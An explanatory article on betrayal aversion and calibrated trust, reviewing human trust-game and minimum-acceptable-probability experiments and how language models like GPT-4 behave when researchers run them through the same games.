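# Betrayal aversion and calibrated trust in language model agents that deal with other agents

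## The trust game and how people play it

Betrayal aversion is a reluctance to take a risk when another person's choice, rather than chance, decides the outcome. Economists measure it by having people play simple games for small sums of money. Researchers now give the same games to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies have begun to use these models as agents that search, send messages, place orders and pay on a user's behalf. These agents often deal with agents that other people run for their own ends, and they have to decide how far to rely on them.

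Suppose a shop's purchasing agent needs 2,000 product descriptions translated into Portuguese. It finds a translation agent, run by a firm the shop has never dealt with, that charges $200 in advance. A good translation would be worth about $600 to the shop, but if the translation agent takes the money and delivers rubbish, the shop won't have lost enough to justify a lawsuit. The purchasing agent can pay everything at once, order a tenth of the job first, pay someone else to check a sample, or walk away. Walking away is safe but gives up a likely gain of $400.

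The trust game reduces this situation to two decisions about money. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced it in 1995 as the "investment game", and economists have used it since to measure trust between strangers.

### The rules, and why selfish players send nothing

Two anonymous players each receive $10. One, the trustor, sends the other, the trustee, any amount from nothing to the full $10. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends. The trustee then chooses how much of the tripled money to return, and the game ends. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

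If the trustor sends x dollars and the trustee returns y, the payoffs are:

- trustor: 10 − x + y
- trustee: 10 + 3x − y

Suppose the trustor sends $6. The trustee receives $18 and now holds $28, while the trustor holds $4. If the trustee returns half of the $18, the trustor ends with $13 and the trustee with $19, so both have gained. If the trustee returns $6, the trustor is back at $10. If the trustee returns nothing, the trustor ends with $4 and the trustee with $28. EconPort (2006), an online handbook of experimental economics, describes the case in which the trustor sends all $10, leaving the trustor with $0 and the trustee with $40. Any return between $10 and $30 would then leave both at least as well off as when they started.

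Trust creates a gain because each dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total. The trustor breaks even if the trustee returns a third of the tripled money, and shares in the gain only if the trustee returns more.

Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other. The trustee moves last and would only lose money by returning any, so the trustee returns nothing. The trustor can predict this and therefore sends nothing. Both finish with $10 when they could have had $20 each. These strategies are the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is the best one available at every point the game could reach.

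Playing several rounds with the same partner does not make trust an equilibrium if both players know how many rounds there will be. In the last round, the trustee has nothing to gain from later rounds and keeps everything, whatever happened earlier, so the trustor sends nothing. Since the second-to-last round cannot affect the last, the same argument applies there, and so on back to the first round. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, note that the argument fails if the game has some probability of ending after any round. There is then no known last round to reason back from, and trust can be an equilibrium.

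The argument depends on what it assumes about the trustee. If two in three trustees return half of what they receive and the rest return nothing, a dollar sent brings back a dollar on average. If a larger share of trustees return half, sending money is profitable on average, even for an entirely selfish trustor.

### A language model as a player

A language model plays the trust game entirely through text. The researcher writes a prompt that states the rules, assigns the model a role and asks for an amount, then reads the number from the reply. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) also gave each player one of 53 personas generated by GPT-4. Each persona had a name, age, gender, address, job and background, so that the players would vary somewhat as a group of human subjects does. To check that a model understood it had only $10,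 they also counted how often it named an amount within that limit.

Li and colleagues built their prompts from separate parts that they could change one at a time. One part set the model's objective, which was to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk. Another gave the rules, in wording close to what Berg's human subjects had read. A third reported how many of the ten rounds remained and how much the partner had returned on average so far. They wiped the conversation after every round, so that report was the model's only record of its partner. The partner was a short program that always returned the same share of the tripled money. A scripted partner is useful for measurement because the experimenter knows exactly how much trust it deserves.

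A few words in the prompt can change the goals or memories of a model playing the game, which is much harder to do to a person in a laboratory. Any measurement of how much a model trusts therefore describes the model together with its prompt.

### Too much trust and too little

Li and colleagues' scripted partners returned 0, 50 or 100 percent of the tripled money. A trustor who knew this beforehand would send nothing to the first and everything to the other two, and would finish ten rounds with $100, $150 and $300. An agent that sent every partner $5 each round would finish with $50, $125 and $200.

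This agent overtrusts the partner that returns nothing, meaning that it relies on that partner more than the evidence and the stakes justify. It undertrusts the other two, relying on them less than it should. Because it behaves identically in all three cases, the average amount an agent sends does not show whether its trust is well judged. Overtrust is also easier to notice than undertrust, because a missing payment shows up in the accounts and a deal the owner missed does not.

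An agent's choice has to be judged by the evidence it had at the time. Sending $5 to an unknown partner in the first round may be a sensible way to learn about it. Sending $5 in the ninth round to a partner that has returned nothing eight times is a mistake, even if the partner happens to return money that time. Calibrated trust means relying on a partner, checking it or refusing it, whichever gives the best expected result on the evidence available. Checking, or verification, means spending resources to examine a partner's work or claim before relying on it. The original trust game doesn't allow checking, but the purchasing agent in the translation example can do it.

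Exploitability is how much an agent can lose to the partner best able to take advantage of its way of playing. Suppose an agent has $10 in each of two rounds. It sends $2 in the first round, then sends all $10 in the second if at least half of the tripled money comes back. A hostile partner, one that aims to gain at the agent's expense, receives $6, returns $3, then receives $30 and keeps it. The agent finishes with $11, when it could have had $20 by sending nothing. The same rule would do quite well against partners whose behaviour is stable, so good average results do not rule out high exploitability.

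### What people do

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe designed their experiment to rule out reputation, contracts and fear of punishment as reasons for being honest. Their subjects played once, and neither the other players nor the experimenters could connect a decision to a person. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 trustors still sent money. The average was $5.16, and five sent the full $10.

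Of the 28 trustees whose trustor sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the trustor had sent. Croson and Buchan (1999), in *Gender and Culture*, report that the average amount returned was $4.66, so trustors lost 50 cents on average.

Berg and her co-authors then ran the game again with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. Although the summary showed that many trustees had kept everything, trustors sent slightly more than before, $5.36 on average, but the increase was not statistically significant. The average return rose more, to $6.46, so trustors now gained $1.10 on average, though the evidence that returns had changed was weak (significant only at the 10 percent level).

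*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, trustors sent 50 percent of their endowment and trustees returned 37 percent of the money available to them. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis with 84 replications, cites one experiment in which trustors sent 31 percent and another in which they sent 76 percent. Differences in procedure accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in amounts sent. People sent a smaller share when the stakes were higher, when the trustee also started with money, and when the experimenter paid out only a random selection of the decisions.

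People send about half their money, but not all of that may be trust. A trustor might expect a profit, or might simply like giving money to a stranger when the experimenter triples it. James Cox separated the two motives in 2004 by adding a version of the game, which economists call a dictator game, in which the trustee could return nothing and the trustor knew it. Xie and colleagues report the averages as $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. On that comparison, trustors still sent 60 percent as much when they could get nothing back, so only the other $2.40 reflects the hope of a return. Language models raise the same difficulty, since a model that gives money away freely would look trusting in the ordinary game.

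Two online studies have replicated Cox's result for trustors. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) did so with online workers, and *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) did so with American participants from outside universities. Cox had also found that trustees returned less when they received the money automatically than when a trustor chose to send it, which suggested that they were repaying trust and not just being generous, but neither online study reproduced this result.

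The largest recent survey points to similar motives. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) had 7,236 adults play the game, in samples representative of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Trustors sent 60 percent on average. The best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in a dictator game, and the next best was how much they expected to get back. Tolerance for risk, measured with lotteries, added very little. The researchers judged that self-interest could strictly explain only about 44 percent of the sending decisions, because the remaining trustors expected to break even at best or sent amounts at odds with their own forecasts. All the factors they measured still left 82 percent of the variation unexplained, which is a reason to be cautious about saying why people trust.

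When the game is repeated, trustors can consider how their partner has behaved in earlier rounds. *Trusting Behavior in a Repeated Investment Game* (Cochard et al., 2004) compared a single round with seven rounds against the same partner. Trustors sent more in the repeated game, and trustees returned a larger share. Both figures rose until the fifth round and then dropped sharply, and most trustees returned nothing in the last two rounds. Trustees' behavior therefore fit the backward reasoning that predicts no trust at all fairly well at the end of the game, but poorly before then. A trustor who expected the sixth round to go like the first five would have lost money to most partners.

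People do learn from a partner's record, though. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game* is a meta-analysis of 68 studies, with over 8,000 participants, in which people met the same partners several times. The rate at which a partner actually returned money was by far the strongest influence on whom people came to trust. In end rounds like Cochard's, an accurate record can mislead people who learn this way, because the trustee's incentives have changed.

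### Whether trusting paid

Published studies seem to disagree about whether trusting pays. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, observed that trustors lost money on average in the original study and in many later ones, while Kovacs and colleagues found that trusting paid. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules of the game. The last column of the table shows the average amount returned divided by the average amount sent, so anything above $1 is a profit for the trustor.

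| Study | Average sent | Trustee could return | Back per $1 sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, first run | 52% | tripled money | $0.90 |
| Berg and colleagues, after reading past results | 54% | tripled money | $1.21 |
| Johnson and Mislin, 162 replications | 50% | mostly the multiplied money | about $1.11 if tripled |
| Croson and Buchan, students in four countries | about 67% | tripled money and own endowment | about $1.50 |
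| Kovacs and colleagues, six countries | 60% | tripled money and own endowment | about $1.85 on a transfer of half |

The two high figures come from experiments in which trustees could also give from their own starting money. Some trustees in the six-country study did so even when the trustor had sent them little or nothing, so part of that $1.85 is not a reward for trusting. The rules also affect the percentages. The 34 percent return that Kovacs and colleagues report isn't directly comparable to Johnson and Mislin's 37 percent, because it is a share of a total that includes the trustee's own $10, and Johnson and Mislin's total does not. Some experimenters also double the money instead of tripling it to save on costs, in which case a trustee who returns 37 percent hands back 74 cents for each dollar sent.

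Under the original rules, trusting a stranger roughly broke even on average. Individual results varied widely, because most of Berg's trustees either kept the money or returned more than the trustor had sent. A trustor able to tell the two kinds of trustee apart could have made a good profit.

The human habit of sending half is also a poor target for an agent. The trustor's expected earnings rise or fall in a straight line with the amount sent, so a trustor who cares only about expected money should send everything if the expected return on a dollar is above a dollar, and nothing if it is below. Sending half can make sense for someone who dislikes risk, enjoys giving or wants to test a partner before a later round. In a single round, it never earns the most on average unless the expected return on a dollar is exactly a dollar, in which case every amount does equally well.

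### When an AI decides for the other side

All of these averages describe people who were dealing with people, or who believed they were. Johnson and Mislin's larger analysis found that the amount sent depends on whether the counterpart is real or simulated, and *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* gives the direction: people send more to real ones. (The earlier analysis of 84 replications had found no systematic effect.)

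Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested this directly with ChatGPT. In their trust game, each player had 5 units of experimental money, and the trustor could either send 2 units or keep them. If the trustor sent them, the trustee received 6 units and could return any part of that. In some cases ChatGPT made the trustee's decision on behalf of a real participant, who still received the earnings, so the trustor's choice affected a person whether or not ChatGPT made the decision.

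Seventy-four percent of trustors sent the money when a person made the trustee's decision, compared with 62 percent when ChatGPT made it. Human trustees returned slightly less on average when ChatGPT had decided to trust them (2.35 units) than when a person had (2.55 units). Participants' previous use of ChatGPT made no significant difference to how much their decisions lowered payoffs across the study's five games. Participants who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as if it were a person, although they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT often.

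The trustors' caution may have been justified, so the 12-point gap is not necessarily a prejudice. ChatGPT (the 30 January 2023 version) often sent money as trustor but returned little as trustee. The participants could not have learned this during the experiment, because they received no feedback between games. With repeated play, or with the far more capable models of 2026, the gap might well shrink or reverse.

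The study provides at least two human baselines for comparing a language model with people in the same game. A model that sent the money 68 percent of the time under Dvorak and colleagues' rules would seem less trusting than people facing a person but more trusting than people facing an AI. An agent that buys from other agents is closer to the second situation if it knows what its partner is. If it does not know, the relevant comparison is with people in the undisclosed condition, who trusted about as much as they would have trusted a person.

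## How betrayal aversion is measured in people

The ordinary trust game cannot show whether people are averse to betrayal, because a trustor who keeps the money may expect the trustee to be dishonest, or may dislike gambling of any kind. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, therefore asked people how good the odds would have to be for them to take a risk. They compared the answers when another person decided the outcome with the answers when chance did.

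### Bohnet and Zeckhauser's design

The trustor chooses between a sure option, which gives both players $10, and trusting the trustee. If the trustor trusts, the trustee decides whether both players get $15 or the trustor gets $8 and the trustee gets $22. Trusting can leave the trustor $5 better off or $2 worse off than the sure option, and a selfish trustee will always take the $22.

Trustors did not simply say yes or no. Each one stated a minimum acceptable probability (MAP), the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would prefer the risk to the sure $10. The procedure had four steps:

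1. Each trustee privately decides which outcome to pick if the trustor takes the risk.
2. Each trustor, without knowing these decisions, writes down a MAP.
3. The experimenters work out what share of the trustees chose $15 each.
4. If that share is at least as high as the trustor's MAP, the trustor takes the risk, and the decision of the trustor's own partner settles the payoffs. If the share is lower, both players get $10.

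In the original experiment, 9 of the 31 trustees (29 percent) chose the fair split. A trustor who had written 25 percent took the risk, and one who had written 50 percent got $10.

Other participants played the risky dictator game, which has the same payoffs for both people but leaves the outcome to chance. The second person makes no decision, so they can't betray the first. The experimenters used an urn with 29 white marbles out of 100 to match the share of trustworthy trustees. When players stated their MAPs, they knew the odds were in a sealed envelope taped to the blackboard, but not what they were. A third group faced a solo gamble with the same payoffs for the player and no second person.

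Betrayal aversion is the average MAP in the trust game minus the average MAP in the risky dictator game. The solo gamble would be a worse comparison, because a trustor's choice also affects the partner. A generous trustor might accept poor odds, since the partner gains from the risky option either way. A trustor who hates to end up behind might demand better odds, since the bad outcome leaves the partner $14 ahead. Both motives are also present in the risky dictator game, so subtracting its average should cancel them out.

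### Why a truthful answer is best

Misreporting the lowest acceptable share of trustworthy trustees can hurt a trustor but never help. Suppose a trustor would accept the risk if at least 40 percent of trustees were trustworthy. If the trustor writes 60 percent and the true share is between 40 and 60 percent, the trustor gets the sure $10 and misses a risk worth taking. If the trustor writes 20 percent and the true share is between 20 and 40 percent, the trustor has to take a risk not worth taking. For any other share, the false answer leads to the same result as the honest one.

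Bohnet and Zeckhauser compare the MAP question to asking a shopper for the most they would pay for something, when the shopper will pay the market price if it is lower. The argument holds only if a trustor's answer cannot change the odds, so the researchers did not tell trustees about the question until the trustees had decided. Otherwise, trustees might have tried to influence the result.

In theory, the procedure also keeps the trustor's expectations from affecting the cutoff. Two people can both have a cutoff of 40 percent even if one thinks nine in ten strangers are honest and the other thinks one in ten are.

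### The cost of betrayal in dollars

Let p be the chance of the good outcome. A trustor who cares only about average earnings should take the risk if:

15p + 8(1 − p) ≥ 10

This simplifies to 7p ≥ 2, so the threshold is 2/7, or about 29 percent. Now suppose that being betrayed feels as bad as losing a further β dollars. The bad outcome is then worth 8 − β, and the condition becomes:

15p + (8 − β)(1 − p) ≥ 10

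p ≥ (2 + β) / (7 + β)

If betrayal feels like losing an extra $1, the threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5 percent. If it feels like losing an extra $3, the threshold is 5/10, or 50 percent.

The formula can also be used to work out the extra cost of betrayal implied by a stated MAP. A trustor who cares about average earnings and states a MAP of 54 percent, the average in the trust game, behaves as if betrayal cost an extra $3.87, nearly twice the $2 that the betrayal takes away. The most common answer in the trust game was 75 percent, which implies an extra cost of $13, more than the entire sure payoff. A stranger's decision over a few dollars seems unlikely to hurt that much. Some of these trustors may have been very cautious about risk in general, and others may have written down a number that sounded safe without working out what it meant.

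### Results in six countries

Bohnet and Zeckhauser's 145 participants were students in the Boston area. The average MAP was 54 percent in the trust game, 32 percent in the risky dictator game and 37 percent in the solo gamble. The 22-point gap between the first two was statistically significant, but the difference between the last two was not. On average, the students wanted much better odds when a person decided the outcome than when an urn did, and it made little difference whether the urn also decided another person's earnings.

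In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) added 688 students from five other countries, for a total of 833, and scaled the payoffs to local wages.

| Country | MAP, trust game | MAP, risky dictator game | Gap in points | Trustworthy trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 25 | 32% |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 22 | 29% |
| Turkey | 49% | 33% | 16 | 46% |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 11 | 28% |
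| China | 58% | 49% | 9 | 29% |
| Brazil | 51% | 43% | 8 | 35% |
| All six | 55% | 40% | 15 | |

The gap is positive in all six countries. The evidence for it is strong in Oman and the United States, somewhat weaker in Turkey, and marginal in Switzerland, where the gap is significant only at the 10 percent level in the simplest test. The gaps in Brazil and China could be due to chance. Only 21 to 49 people per country stated a MAP in each game, so the ranking of countries is not very reliable. Only Oman's gap differed significantly from that of the whole sample.

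Most people are cautious about risk even when nobody can betray them, and the dollar formula above doesn't account for this. Bohnet and colleagues correct for it by using the MAP in the risky dictator game as the baseline. If that MAP is s, and betrayal makes the bad outcome worse by b times the difference in value between the bad outcome and the good one, the MAP in the trust game should be (s + b) / (1 + b). For someone whose MAPs matched the overall averages of 40 percent in the risky dictator game and 55 percent in the trust game, b is one third.

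The Brazilian result shows why it helps to separate expectations from preferences. Surveys regularly find that Brazilians are among the least trusting people in the world, yet the Brazilian students had the smallest gap. They may expect dishonesty more often than other people do but not mind it any more.

Betrayal aversion cost the American trustors little. With 29 percent of trustees trustworthy, trusting earned $10.03 on average, so a trustor who refused and took the sure $10 gave up three cents. In Turkey, where 46 percent were trustworthy, trusting earned an average of 11.22 points against a sure 10, but a trustor with the average MAP of 49 percent still refused. A high MAP greatly reduces expected earnings only when the share of trustworthy partners is well above 2/7.

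### When people would rather trust than gamble

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, asked a more direct question and got nearly the opposite result. Students at Cornell received $5, which they could keep or hand to a trustee. If they handed it over, it became $20, and the trustee either kept everything or returned $10. The same students decided whether to bet $5 on a draw from an urn that would pay either $10 or nothing.

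The researchers told the students the odds, which were the same for both decisions. To make sure the stated odds were true, they had collected the trustees' decisions in advance and sorted the trustees into two groups, one 80 percent trustworthy and the other 46 percent.

| Chance of getting $10 | Gave the money to a trustee | Bet the money on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 78% |

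At 46 percent, risking $5 returned $4.60 on average, so anyone who cared only about money should have refused both. Most students refused the urn, but a majority trusted the person. At 80 percent, the difference between the two decisions was not significant.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people are reluctant to signal distrust to a particular person, even an anonymous one they will never meet. People answering a MAP question don't have to do that, because they set conditions in advance for a whole group of possible partners. In another of their experiments, more than 60 percent of trustors handed over the money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35 percent when they would get a partner only if they handed it over.

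The two research teams' games also differed in other ways. Refusing to trust left Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trustee with nothing, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustee still got $10, so refusing was stingier in the Cornell game. The Cornell urn also paid only the student, so it was a solo gamble rather than a risky dictator game. Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested the second difference in another experiment, in which 57 percent of participants trusted a person and 25 percent bet on a coin flip. When the coin flip also paid another participant what a trustee would have received, only 28 percent took the bet. Generosity therefore doesn't seem to explain why people preferred to trust.

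Both teams may be right, since they asked different questions. Someone can demand good odds before agreeing to deal with strangers and still find it awkward to turn down a particular stranger.

### Whether unknown odds explain the gap

A trustor who states a MAP does not know how many trustees are trustworthy. Economists call unknown odds "ambiguity", and many people dislike it. For example, they prefer to bet on an urn whose mix of colours they know. Bohnet and colleagues argued that this dislike could not affect their results, because the trustor takes the risk only if the true odds are at least as high as the MAP.

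Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) disagree in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*. The cutoff argument applies only to people who consider each possible share of trustworthy partners separately, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. A trustor may instead see a single prospect that could end in $15, $10 or $8 with unknown odds. Raising the MAP makes the $10 more likely and the $8 less likely, so a person who dislikes unknown odds can make the outcome more certain by stating a higher MAP.

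They illustrate this with an imaginary player who does not mind betrayal and whose true cutoff is about 25 percent. In the trust game, the player has a hunch that 29 percent of trustees are trustworthy, but is only half confident in it and otherwise considers every share equally likely. In the risky dictator game, the player has no hunch and considers all odds equally likely. If the player is indifferent to ambiguity, the best MAP is 25 percent in both games. If the player strongly dislikes ambiguity, the best MAP is 73 percent in the trust game and 39 percent in the risky dictator game. With a milder dislike, based on typical findings in experiments on risk, the figures are 40 and 31 percent. The example depends on beliefs that the researchers chose, so it shows that ambiguity could produce a gap like the one in the data, but not that it did.

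Their experiment, with 248 students in Rotterdam, provides more direct evidence. Each student could win €15 by betting on an uncertain event, and the researchers measured which known probability of winning the student found equally attractive. Some students bet on the hidden mark on a card, some on which snack another student would pick, and some on what another student would do as trustee. Students disliked the unknown odds only when they bet on the card. They were no more averse to betting on a trustee's decision than on a snack, which suggests that they did not strongly fear betrayal.

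However, some of these bets paid out when the trustee was selfish. A student who wins €15 that way has not really been betrayed, so the experiment is a fairly indirect test of how people feel when they rely on someone and are let down. Students did respond less to differences in likelihood when a trustee's decision was involved. This would make trusting relatively attractive at poor odds and relatively unattractive at good ones, which fits Fetchenhauer and Dunning's data.

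In *Testing the elicitation procedure of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, Polipciuc and Strobel (2021) registered a test of whether MAPs depend on the odds people think they face. A true cutoff would not depend on those odds. The resulting paper, *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, reports that people state lower MAPs when their prospects are worse. This is a problem for the whole method, but the effect runs in the opposite direction to the example Li, Turmunkh and Wakker constructed, in which the player is more pessimistic about trustees than about the urn and states a higher MAP for trustees.

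The finding fits better with a possibility that Bohnet and colleagues mention in a footnote. Players may suspect that stingy experimenters have set poor odds in the risky dictator game. Bohnet and colleagues thought this would not matter, since beliefs about the odds should not affect MAPs. But if pessimism does lower MAPs, this suspicion would lower them only in the risky dictator game, creating a gap between the games even if nobody minded betrayal.

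Some people also misunderstand the question. In each of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's sessions, one to three players failed the comprehension quiz at first, and the researchers had to correct them before continuing. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker mention a 2016 replication with clearer instructions, which presented the odds as frequencies and worked out each MAP from a list of simple choices. Players understood this version better, but the main result did not change. Confusion probably makes MAPs noisier but does not cause the gap.

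### Differences between people

In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) had each of 56 students play both games to measure each student's betrayal aversion. The students chose between the risk and the sure payoff at 19 probabilities instead of naming a number. They also knew that the odds in both games came from the decisions of the same group of trustees, which should remove any suspicion that the experimenters had rigged the chance version.

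The average gap fell to 4 points (53.5 percent against 49.4 percent). Forty-five percent of the students wanted better odds from a person than from chance, by an average of 24 points, while 32 percent accepted worse odds from a person, by an average of 21 points. The remaining 23 percent treated the two games alike. A student's betrayal aversion was not significantly related to their caution in ordinary gambles.

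The average may be small because earlier gaps partly reflected different beliefs about the odds, or because students who answered the same question twice tended to repeat themselves. Bohnet and colleagues had given each person only one game because people in their pilot studies stuck close to their first answer. But that habit would shrink the gaps in both directions, and many of them were large. Some of the spread must be noise, since anyone who answers carelessly twice will look either betrayal averse or the reverse.

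### Hiding the partner's decision

Another way to isolate betrayal is to keep the partner and the odds the same but prevent the trustor from finding out what the partner did. Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser used this method in *What you don't know won't hurt you*. In their game, the safe option paid each player $5, and trusting led either to $15 each or to $2 for the trustor and $28 for the trustee.

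When trustors' payoffs depended on their own partners, 65 percent trusted. In a second version, trustors who took the risk received a payoff drawn at random from the decisions of all the trustees in the session, while each partner was still paid according to their own decision. The odds were the same, but trustors could not tell whether their own partner had betrayed them, and 92 percent took the risk. When a third group could choose between the two payment methods, everyone took the risk, and 46 percent chose not to learn what their partner had done.

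This is stronger evidence than a gap in MAPs because it comes from simple choices that people are unlikely to misunderstand. It also helps address a rival explanation that Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered, that people dislike giving up control to someone else. Other people's decisions set the trustor's payoff in both versions, so a dislike of losing control should have affected both. The result is also compatible with Fetchenhauer and Dunning's, since refusing to trust is equally rude in both versions. The trustors avoided learning that a particular partner had cheated them, which is narrower than a general reluctance to rely on people.

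Other comparisons between human and computer decisions have had mixed results. The review *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a brain-imaging study in which trustors took the risk 63 percent of the time when a computer drew the outcome and 49 percent when a human partner had decided. Another person received the trustee's payoff in both cases. Male trustors accounted for the difference. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker cite a 2010 experiment by Houser, Schunk and Winter that found no difference between human decisions and random ones.

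### Betrayal and ordinary loss

A betrayed trustor also loses money, and people tend to dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. In 2026, researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in China tried to separate aversion to betrayal from aversion to loss in a preprint, *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*. Participants could keep a sum of money or take a risk that would either double it or halve it. In one task, chance decided the outcome. In the other, participants believed they were dealing with earlier participants, who would either cooperate, so that both gained, or take half of the money. Taking the risk earned more on average than keeping the money if the chance of success was above one third.

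Participants took the risk less often when they believed a person was involved, and they reported stronger emotions. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the choices, with separate numbers for each participant's dislike of losses and dislike of betrayal. They concluded that betrayal discourages cooperation more than loss does. They also concluded, from recordings of electrical activity in the brain, that the brain registers betrayal earlier than loss.

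The three reviewers for the journal *eLife* doubted much of this. One pointed out that the partner earned money in one task but not in the other, so the "betrayal" number could also include envy or generosity. Bohnet and Zeckhauser designed the risky dictator game to deal with this problem. Another reviewer observed that the number seemed to be zero for about half of the participants, and that the preferred model fitted the data only slightly better than the alternatives. The partners' odds of cooperating were also invented, and six participants said they doubted the partners were real. The sample size is given as 49 in one place in the preprint and 42 in another.

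In their reply, the researchers promised to tone down their claims, add checks, and describe the number more cautiously as an aversion to a partner's expected defection. The preprint is further evidence that people take fewer risks when the outcome depends on a partner than when it depends on chance, but it doesn't yet explain why.

### How betrayal aversion can keep trustees honest

Betrayal aversion makes people turn down profitable deals, but Aimone and Houser (2011) argue in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* that it also makes trusting more profitable for everyone. Many trustees care to some extent about how the trustor feels, so they are less willing to betray if they know that betrayal would hurt the trustor.

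In the experiments described above, trustees did not know that some trustors would never learn what their partner had done, and 66 percent of them chose to betray. Aimone and Houser then repeated the version with random payoffs, but explained the arrangement to everybody. This time 85 percent of trustees chose to betray, although the money at stake was the same. The average value of trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, below the safe $5, and the share of trustors who took the risk fell from 92 to 59 percent.

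The new version also put trustors and trustees in one room, where they heard each other's instructions, whereas earlier groups had sat in separate rooms. This might have affected the trustees' decisions in some other way. But Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, also found that more trustees defect when the trustor cannot find out.

The benefit depends on trustees knowing that they might upset someone and wanting to avoid it. A trustee who cares only about money will take the $28 whether or not this upsets the trustor. A trustor facing such trustees gains nothing from a reputation for being easily hurt, and can protect themselves only by refusing to trust.

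### How firm the effect is

There is fairly good evidence that many people dislike being betrayed and will give up money to avoid it. The MAP experiments and the experiments with hidden decisions both support this, and they have quite different weaknesses. The size of the effect is much less certain, and betrayal aversion may not be a stable trait. *Group identity and betrayal* (2022) describes two nearly identical experiments, run seven months apart, of which only the first found betrayal aversion.

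Who counts as betrayal averse also depends on the measure. *Conditional cooperation and betrayal aversion* (2017) compared the standard measure, which uses real money, with one based on imagined scenarios. People who cooperate only when others do were more betrayal averse on the scenario measure, but not on the standard one.

There is therefore no single human figure to compare a language model with when it plays the same games. Its answers have to be compared with human answers to the same question, with the same payoffs and the same information about the odds. A gap of 10 points, for example, would be less than half the gap Bohnet and Zeckhauser found among American students, but more than twice the gap Aimone and colleagues found.

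## How to test a language model for betrayal aversion

In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave language models the two games that Bohnet and Zeckhauser had compared. They wanted to know whether models could stand in for human subjects, so they compared the models' choices with people's and did not calculate betrayal aversion.

### The 2024 experiments

Xie and colleagues tested ten models, not counting a long-context variant of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was the most capable, and the others included versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model answered as each of the 53 personas and wrote out that persona's beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding. Some prompts told the model to forget that it was an AI.

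The characters played six games, starting with the trust game and the dictator game. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game, where the recipient can't send anything back. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Xie and colleagues took it as a sign that GPT-4 expects reciprocity, as people do. But the possibility of a return added only 60 cents to what GPT-4 sent, compared with $2.40 for the human subjects.

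The next two games were Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game and risky dictator game, with the original payoffs. The models had trouble stating a MAP, so the researchers asked for a decision at each of ten probabilities, from 10 to 100 percent, and plotted the share of characters who took the risk at each. GPT-4's characters took the risk more often as the odds improved, and its curves were closest to the human curves. Vicuna-13b's choices hardly changed with the odds. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 perceives risk much as people do.

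Betrayal aversion is the horizontal distance between a model's curves for the two games. A rising curve shows only that a player pays attention to the odds, as a player with no fear of betrayal also would. The researchers plotted both curves but did not measure the distance between them or test whether it differed from zero.

Their prompts would also have made the gap between the two games hard to interpret. Both prompts ended by asking whether the model would trust the other player, even though the other player makes no decision in the risky dictator game. If the word "trust" makes a model more willing or more wary, it could do so in both games and hide part of the gap.

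The fifth game copied Fetchenhauer and Dunning's comparison between trusting a person and betting on an urn, with a 46 percent chance of success. Seventy-two percent of GPT-4's characters trusted the person, and 21 percent took the bet. This is the opposite of betrayal aversion, and the 51-point gap is about twice what Fetchenhauer and Dunning found in people.

Generosity might explain much of it. Trusting created $20 for the two players, however the other player divided it, while keeping the $5 left the other player with nothing. The bet could pay only the character who took it. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found that paying a second person made little difference to how often people gambled, but Xie and colleagues did not run this check on GPT-4. A model that gives a stranger $6.3 out of $10 with nothing in return might well take a poor risk because it benefits someone else.

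In the sixth game, 16 pairs of characters played the trust game repeatedly. GPT-4's trustees usually returned more than the trustor had sent, and the amounts changed smoothly from round to round. GPT-3.5 was more erratic.

The researchers also changed how they described the partner in the ordinary trust game. Most models sent more to a human than to another language model. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent 40 cents more than usual to a human and 84 cents less than usual to a language model. However, the prompts described the partners as "a real person" and "a complicated LLM", and the word "complicated" may have led some models to send less. The models were also playing human characters, so these amounts may reflect predictions of how people would treat an AI.

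Other small changes had similar effects. GPT-4 sent 76 cents more to a partner described as female than to one described as male, a larger difference than the 60 cents it added when the partner could return money. Most models sent less when told they must not trust the other player, but only a few also sent more when told they needed to trust them.

### Tests of newer models

No published test of a 2025 or 2026 model appears to change only whether a partner or chance decides the outcome, though several studies come close.

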